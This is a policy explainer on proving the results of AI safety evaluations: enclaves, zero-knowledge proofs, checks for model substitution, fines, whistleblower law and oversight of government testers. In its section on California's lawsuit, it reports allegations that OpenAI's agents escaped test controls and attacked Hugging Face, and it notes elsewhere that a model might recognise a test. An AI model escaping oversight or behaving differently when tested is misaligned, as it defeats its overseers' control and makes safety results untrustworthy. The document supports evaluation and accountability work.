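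To test M this way, the company and the evaluator would first agree on a program that sends requests to a model and scores the answers. They would start it in an enclave at a data centre that neither of them owns and check the attestation. The company would then send version 3 with its filters, and the evaluator would send its 2,000 requests, all encrypted. At the end, the enclave would sign a statement containing the result, "4 failures in 2,000", and the hashes of the model, filters, requests and scoring software. The regulator would compare these hashes with the ones on file.

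The evaluator could then remove "proof that version 3 gave the answers" from the form's list of things the evaluator did not assess. The company also could not have adjusted its filter to block the requests, because it would never have seen them. If people rather than software score the answers, the attestation covers only the answers, not the scores.

#### From GPT-2 to a commercial model

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt et al.) describes an early trial in 2024 involving staff of the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute), Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. In place of secret material, they used GPT-2, a small and already old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds to transfer the files and compute the result.

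In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a fuller system that posts the result to a public log with hashes of the model, test code and test data. They tested it on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclave had no GPU, the chip that normally runs AI models, so it was about 100 times slower than an ordinary GPU. The paper reports that it cost 21.7 times as much, but the prices it lists, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), differ by a factor of about 48.

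They also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave, which lowered its score on a general knowledge benchmark from 58.9% to 51.4%. Their system can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two behave alike. A result for a compressed copy of M would therefore fall outside the evaluation boundary for version 3.

Newer enclaves include a GPU. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August 2026 that two outside evaluators had used one to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation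 of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

The pilot is impressive, but a regulator should not copy it exactly. The plan let each side hide parts of its code if those parts used only approved functions that could not send data out. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting all of Google's code to fit this rule would have been too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system exactly, and the evaluators relied on Google's services to sign and check the attestation.

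Enclaves protect their users only if the cloud provider and the chip maker do not conspire against them. In this case the cloud provider was also the company under test. That is acceptable in a cooperative pilot, but a regulator who suspects a company of cheating should use another provider.

#### Speed

Estimates of how much enclaves slow a model down vary widely. Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for Confidential.ai, a company in the enclave business, measured a slowdown of 1–3% on well-configured machines and 30–40% with standard software settings in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. On an older type of GPU, *EnclaveX* (2026) found that models produced 35–63% fewer tokens per second, with smaller losses for larger batches. Even a 63% loss matters little for a test of 2,000 requests.

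Enclaves could also help with the deepest level of access, in which evaluators examine a model's internal activity. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe a trial by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters. The enclave slowed ordinary use by about 7%, and use with tools for reading internal activity by about a third. The trial ran on a platform from Tinfoil, which also published the account. It showed that the tools work in an enclave, but because GLM-5.1's weights are public, it did not show that a company would trust an enclave with its secrets.

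#### Who has the machine

Enclaves are weakest against someone who can physically tamper with the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one chip maker's system, explains that users have to trust AMD's manufacturing, firmware and handling of keys, and that the guarantee doesn't cover physical attacks. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), researchers have carried out such attacks with equipment costing less than $1,000, and some attacks can extract the signing keys. With a stolen key, M's maker could sign a result for a test that never took place.

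An attestation also does not show where the chip is. *Proof of Cloud* suggests matching the attestation with a second signed statement from the cloud provider's own hardware, to confirm that the machine is in the provider's data centre. A regulator should require something like this, because a company that keeps the machine on its own premises has physical access to it, and chip makers exclude attackers with that access from their guarantees.

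Few officials could check all this themselves. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, cites as a precedent the NIST programme that has validated cryptographic products for federal use since 1995. A similar programme could approve a standard enclave test program, so that agencies would not each have to examine the code. This could also save time, since Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now delay these tests more than computing does.

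### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights or relying on a chip maker. The company first commits to the weights. For each answer, its software then produces a proof that those weights turned the request into the answer. Roughly, the software expresses the model's calculation as a huge set of equations. A false step would violate so many of them that checking a few random combinations is enough to detect it.

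The price has fallen quickly. In 2024 a system called zkLLM needed around 15 minutes to prove one output of a model with 13 billion parameters, according to Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. Anthropic's FlashProve has since handled Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 401 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token. *Sable* (2026) gives its cost as 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter and token. For 1,024 tokens, that is:

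0.56 × 10⁻¹² × 16.15 × 10⁹ × 1,024 ≈ 9 seconds

If M were the same size and each request and answer together came to 1,024 tokens, proving all 2,000 answers would take about five hours on one GPU. Proving every answer for millions of customers would be much less practical. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that, in the two published systems that gave a comparison, proving is 10 to 1,000 times slower than running the model. Practice break-ins would also take much longer to prove than chat requests, because their transcripts are far longer and part of the work grows faster than the length of the text.

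Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that the usual proofs cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while real services use a different kind of arithmetic. The two can give different answers, especially in long texts, so the proof may apply to a close copy of M rather than to M itself.

Song's own system checks a random sample of the calculations the real service performed. Its default settings, however, would let a provider replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would make the proof about 6.6 times as expensive. A regulator who receives such a proof needs to know what limit it used.

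Other researchers save time by sampling. Anchuri and colleagues' method takes milliseconds on a model with 7 billion parameters, but it reveals some of the model's internal values and is designed to catch only substitute models that behave very differently. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a single run on a model with 70 billion parameters. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes systems for proving the outputs of language models as still at an early stage.

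### Whether customers get the same model

Even if version 3 passed the test, customers may be using something else. Song lists ways for a provider to save money, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times, compressing the weights or cutting the time a model spends reasoning. Any of these could change M's failure rate, even if nobody meant to deceive the regulator.

A regulator can check whether a cheaper model has replaced version 3 by sending the same questions to the public service and to a trusted copy of version 3, then comparing the answers. Suppose version 3 gives a certain answer 60% of the time and the cheaper model gives it 50% of the time. If the service always uses the cheaper model, the regulator needs about 150 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the service uses the cheaper model for only one question in ten, the rate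 falls to 59%, and the regulator needs about 15,000 questions for the same chance and risk.

More sensitive tests compare the model's internal values or repeat its calculation exactly. Song points out that these tests require the weights, the full text the model received and the random numbers it used, which customers of a closed model do not have. A regulator could partly solve this problem by having the company keep version 3 in an enclave as a reference copy.

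The questions should include cyberattack requests, since a company could send only those to a different model. If the answers differ, the regulator should ask why before accusing anyone, because an ordinary filter update could also change them.

Schnabl and colleagues propose a stronger check, in which the public service itself runs in enclaves and every answer comes with a signed link to the audited model. A large provider might be able to accept the 1–3% overhead, but it would have to convert all the servers that run M.

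### How the methods compare

| Method | What it can prove | What it assumes | Cost | Largest demonstration | Government use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | A file has not changed since a certain date | Someone checks the file that the company actually uses | Minutes of computing | No practical size limit | Proposed for a grant agency |
| Signed log | Nobody has removed or altered an entry | Outsiders keep and compare copies | Very small | Public logs of website certificates | Proposed for a grant agency |
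| Hardware attestation | This program ran on this model and data, with this result | An honest chip maker, sound software and no physical tampering | 1–63% slower with a GPU, depending on the set-up | About 744 billion parameters, on an open model | Singapore, in a 2026 pilot; British staff, in a 2024 trial with stand-ins |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced this answer | Sound cryptography, and arithmetic close enough to the real service's | 10 to 1,000 times slower | About 401 billion parameters | None known |
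| Statistical identity test | The public service's answers differ from those of the tested model | A trusted copy, and accounts the company cannot recognise | About 150 to 15,000 questions in the example | Needs only answers, so size is no obstacle | None known |

A regulator could require hash commitments and signed logs now, because they take so few resources. Attested tests are worth the extra trouble when the evaluator's requests must stay secret or it is unclear which model answered. It is too early to require zero-knowledge proofs, but a regulator could accept one from a company that offers it.

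### What a valid proof leaves open

Cryptography and secure hardware can prove that a given test, run on a given model, produced a given result, but not that the test measured the right thing or that the testers tried hard enough. Suppose the regulator receives a valid attestation that version 3 gave usable help with four of the 2,000 requests on file. The attestation would be just as valid if the requests were too crude, if real attackers would try each one 50 times, or if M recognised the test.

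Attestations cannot prove that a company ran no other tests, so it could send the regulator only the best of 20 attested runs. To prevent this, the regulator can refuse any result unless the enclave recorded the test in a public log before it began, and can ask about every entry without a published result.

But the company can test M on its own ordinary machines, where no enclave records the test. If its engineers found that M helps with 5% of requests in Portuguese, an attested test in English would not reveal it. The regulator would have to learn this from the company's records or from someone who was there.

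## Enforcing honest reporting and checking the government's own testers

An inspector who catches one false report will deter the next only if being caught costs a company more than it hoped to gain. The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will report honestly if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from misreporting

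Suppose M's maker changes one record so that its 500 requests support the claim of "fewer than 1%". It can then release version 3 two weeks early and earn an extra $5 million. An inspector who checks 50 of the records has a 10% chance of finding the change, so the penalty would have to exceed $50 million for the change to lose money on average. If the chance of detection were 50%, a penalty just over $10 million would be enough.

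### What the maximum fines can deter

Fines under the American state laws are far below these amounts. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), allows at most $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, in New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets the same two limits. These fines apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine for a first violation.

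Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose the fine if the provider breaks its duties under the Act, supplies misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation.

| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain it deters at a 10% chance of detection | Chance of detection needed to deter a gain of 5 million |
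|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 | Even certainty is not enough |
| RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, first violation | $1 million | $100,000 | Even certainty is not enough |
| RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, later violations | $3 million | $300,000 | Even certainty is not enough |
| EU AI Act, for a company with a turnover of €10 billion | €300 million | €30 million | 1.7% |

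A state could count one false report as several violations. The report might contain a misleading statement, make the company's published risk summary non-compliant and breach the company's own safety framework. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, but it would take 50 to reach $50 million.

Legislators in California and New York considered higher fines. California cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York reduced its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. With a $30 million fine, a 17% chance of detection would have been enough to deter the $5 million gain.

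A reasonable argument for low fines is that these laws penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, so higher fines would give its lawyers a reason to remove every specific promise. Legislators could avoid this by reserving the highest fines for false records and misleading statements, and basing those fines on revenue, as the EU does.

The wording of a ban matters as much as the fine. SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about "catastrophic risk", which it defines to include expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, but includes cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. The claim about M concerns help for human attackers, so a false figure of 0.4% might not break that ban. It would probably break a separate ban if the company's framework promised the test and the company lied about carrying it out.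 Illinois uses the same definition, and both states exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption protects honest mistakes, but it also lets a dishonest company argue that its false statement qualifies.

### California's case against OpenAI

Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The law requires developers to report loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury, or fits one of a few other narrow categories. Older laws can sometimes fill gaps like this.

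California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated anyway. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 15 November, about four months after the attack. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests ran under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI can still contest these allegations in court.

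The unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person who received a misleading statement. If M's maker misled 100,000 customers, the penalties could reach $250 million. An official who finds that an AI law does not cover a false claim should ask a consumer protection lawyer before giving up.

### Costs other than fines

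Becker's condition is too simple if "penalty" means only the fine. Customers may also leave a company that falsified a safety test if they hear about it. But a hospital that has built its software around M cannot switch quickly. Losing a licence can end a business. American AI laws do not require developers to hold one, but an evaluator that lost its designation as an IVO could lose most of its work. In the EU, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, which would cost most companies far more than $1 million.

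The company pays the fine, but the person who changes the record may be a manager whose bonus depends on the release date. American courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison over the emissions fraud, one of them for seven years. The penalty sections of the three state AI laws apply to developers and do not mention their executives. Since 2002, the chief executives of American listed companies have had to certify their financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. Legislators could require a named executive to sign the test report on M, with a similar penalty for knowingly signing a false one.

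### New York City's audits of hiring software

A large fine is useless if nobody looks for violations. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts separately, so a persistent offender could owe more than $500,000 a year. That penalty is harsher for a mid-sized employer than SB 53's is for a frontier developer.

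Few employers seem to have worried about it. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no public audit broke the law, decided that the law did not apply or never used such a tool. An employer whose audit found bias also had a reason not to publish it, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost more than the fine.

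The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, although rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's enforcement. The department had found one violation among 32 companies, and the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations when they reviewed the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about such software to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

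The department said it would follow most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better inspections should raise the chance of detecting violations, but only the city council can stop employers from deciding for themselves whether the law applies.

Illinois has partly avoided this problem. From January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. The state will publish a list of developers that have filed and can charge those that haven't $1,000 a day. Officials can then compare the list with the companies known to train such models. Legislators could also require any company that considers itself exempt to sign a short explanation.

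The Illinois law also makes enforcement harder because only the attorney general can sue for these violations, but the section on annual audits entitles that office only to a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The redactions have to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but those reasons could justify removing much of the evidence about M. The attorney general might need a subpoena to find out whether there is a case.

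### Whistleblowers

Employees can raise the chance of detection more cheaply than inspectors can. If five people know that somebody changed the record, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is about 23%. Including the inspector's 10% chance of detecting the change brings the total to about 30%. People are less likely to come forward if they could lose their jobs for it.

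SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Illinois copied most of this and added its emergency management agency to the list of authorities.

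These protections are strong, but they cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. At the company that makes M, that probably includes the engineer who runs the cyber tests, but not a salesperson who notices that an advertisement contradicts the results or a technician who is told to delete the logs. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the salesperson and the technician if they reasonably believed that the company had broken a law, but not if they reported a danger that broke no law.

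SB 53 also does not cover contractors, though an earlier version of the bill did. This is a serious gap for evaluations because a company may hire contractors to write the requests or score the answers. The contractor who marked an answer "usable" may be the only person who knows that someone later changed it to "refused". The law does not cover the staff of outside evaluators either, because they do not work for the developer.

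The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists no section on whistleblowers, but New York's general employment law protects former employees and many independent contractors, including those who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A contractor in New York may therefore be better protected than one in California, although only California has whistleblower rules specific to AI. The EU's whistleblower directive, which covers reports of violations of the AI Act, also protects contractors and people who work for suppliers.

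Companies worry that wider whistleblower protection would expose trade secrets. That is a good reason to protect confidential reports to a regulator but not leaks to the press, which SB 53 does not protect. The worry does not justify excluding people by job title or contract. A better rule would cover anyone who took part in a test or had access to its records.

Legislators could also pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. At those rates, a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000 from a $1 million fine, which is not much for someone who may never work at a leading AI company again.

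### Rewards for verified companies

A law can also reward companies that let outsiders check them. Connecticut's pilot does this by offering verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This attracts companies that aren't legally required to be verified. It may help an honest small firm that jurors don't know, and it gives the court evidence from someone other than the experts each side has hired.

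A certificate could protect a poor product. Kalkar and colleagues quote a warning that a verifier who sees only what the developer chooses to show is "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". If an intruder used M to steal a clinic's patient records, the clinic could lose its lawsuit because a test had missed the weakness.

In American courts, official approval protects companies from lawsuits in some cases more than in others. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration's full approval of a medical device blocks most claims under state law that the device was unsafe. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a patient sue a drug company over a warning label that the same agency had approved. The court noted in *Riegel* that the agency spends an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each device. Five evaluators working on M for 20 days would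 spend about 800 hours, with less experience and no comparable power to demand data. Verification of an AI system should therefore carry only the weaker protection, as in *Wyeth*, for now.

A legal benefit also increases the gain from misreporting. If a certificate is likely to save M's maker $20 million in damages, and there is a 10% chance of detecting that it was obtained dishonestly, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to deter misreporting. Cancelling the certificate is not enough, because a dishonest company would keep the benefit nine times out of ten.

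Connecticut and any state that copies it could limit the damage in three ways. The verification should count as evidence that the other side can rebut, never as immunity. The company should lose the benefit of verification if it withheld records from the verifier. The injured person's lawyers should be able to read the full report, under a court order if necessary, to find out what the verifier did not test.

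### When one agency sets the standard and applies it

Government testers can also make mistakes or come under pressure, and fines on companies don't address either problem. Under Executive Order 14409, the National Security Agency (NSA) helps build the classified cyber benchmark, and its director decides which models have crossed the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the position to catch an error.

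The errors most likely to survive are those that favour the company. If faulty scoring software gave M too high a score, the company would have good reason to complain. If the software missed half of M's successful attacks, the company might not notice, and would have little reason to report the error if it did. The NSA also has its own interest, because it gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign networks, so a model that is good at cyberattacks is useful to it as well as dangerous.

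There are practical reasons for the arrangement. The NSA probably knows more than any other agency about which attacks matter, and a second body would use up some of the 30 days available for testing. These are reasons to have the NSA design the test, but they don't explain why nobody else should check the results.

### The case against secrecy, and the replies

Critics also object to the secrecy around the White House's voluntary testing framework. *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the secrecy defeats the purpose of testing, which is to give the public a second opinion on a company's claims. People may suspect favouritism if the government approves a model, or a grudge if it restricts one, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. Londoño also asks whether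 a company that made a false safety claim could still be held liable after the government had approved its model.

One reply is that companies can train on published tests. Another is that publishing details of successful attacks would help real attackers. Even a published threshold could do some harm, because a developer might tune its model to score just below it.

These replies justify keeping the test items, the successful attacks and perhaps the threshold secret, but not the definition of a covered model, the testers' qualifications or the number of models tested. Londoño accepts that some details should stay classified and asks for targeted restrictions instead of a blanket one, which seems right. His conclusion that a framework like this is worse than none goes too far, since a secret test can still lead a company to fix a dangerous flaw.

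### CAISSI and the White House

CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, is less independent than its place in a civilian department suggests. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

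An Associated Press investigation followed on 8 November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. One director was hired and fired within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute was acting director. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

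Critics fear that officials could change or bury findings to please the technology industry. The White House wants the United States to lead in AI, so an unfavourable result about an American model is unwelcome there. A White House official told The Information that the reason for the move was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Others told the AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and the extra money it needs.

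Both accounts of the new arrangement rely on unnamed sources, and neither includes an example of anyone changing a finding. But outsiders cannot detect such a change when a centre publishes nothing. Even an accurate report from CAISSI will now be harder to trust, so an official who receives one about M should ask who reviewed it before release and what they changed.

### Checking the government's testers

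| Remedy | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors | Faulty tests and scoring | They may depend on the same department for money |
| Published criteria | Rules that change to suit one company | They do not reveal whether the agency followed them |
| Inspectors general | Broken procedures and improper pressure | The president can dismiss many of them |
| Reports to legislatures | Missing tests and unexplained delays | The agency writes the report, and legislators may ignore it |

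The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. They have secure facilities and relevant experience, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for income. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centres would be independent of M's maker but less independent of the NSA, because the Defense Department includes the NSA and also funds the centres through its contracts. Their assessors should therefore be able to report disagreements directly to Congress.

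Publishing the criteria is the easiest safeguard. If the threshold has to stay secret, the NSA could publish a hash of it before testing begins and reveal the number to an inspector afterwards. The inspector could then confirm that nobody had moved the threshold after seeing M's score.

Inspectors general are watchdogs inside federal agencies who report to both the agency's head and Congress. They can examine classified work, which makes them better suited than most outsiders to checking the NSA's process. But their independence is fragile. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and a federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. The White House has no inspector general, so moving decisions there from the Commerce Department makes them harder to examine.

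Reports to a legislature work best when the law sets their date and contents. Congress asked in August why CAISSI had stopped publishing, and three months later the AP still described the centre as silent. A statute could require an annual report that lists how many models the centre tested, how many crossed a threshold, which tests it abandoned and whether anyone outside the centre changed a finding. Committees could receive the dangerous details in a classified annex. The law should also let the centre's staff take a suppressed result to those committees without losing their jobs, since they are most likely to know about it.
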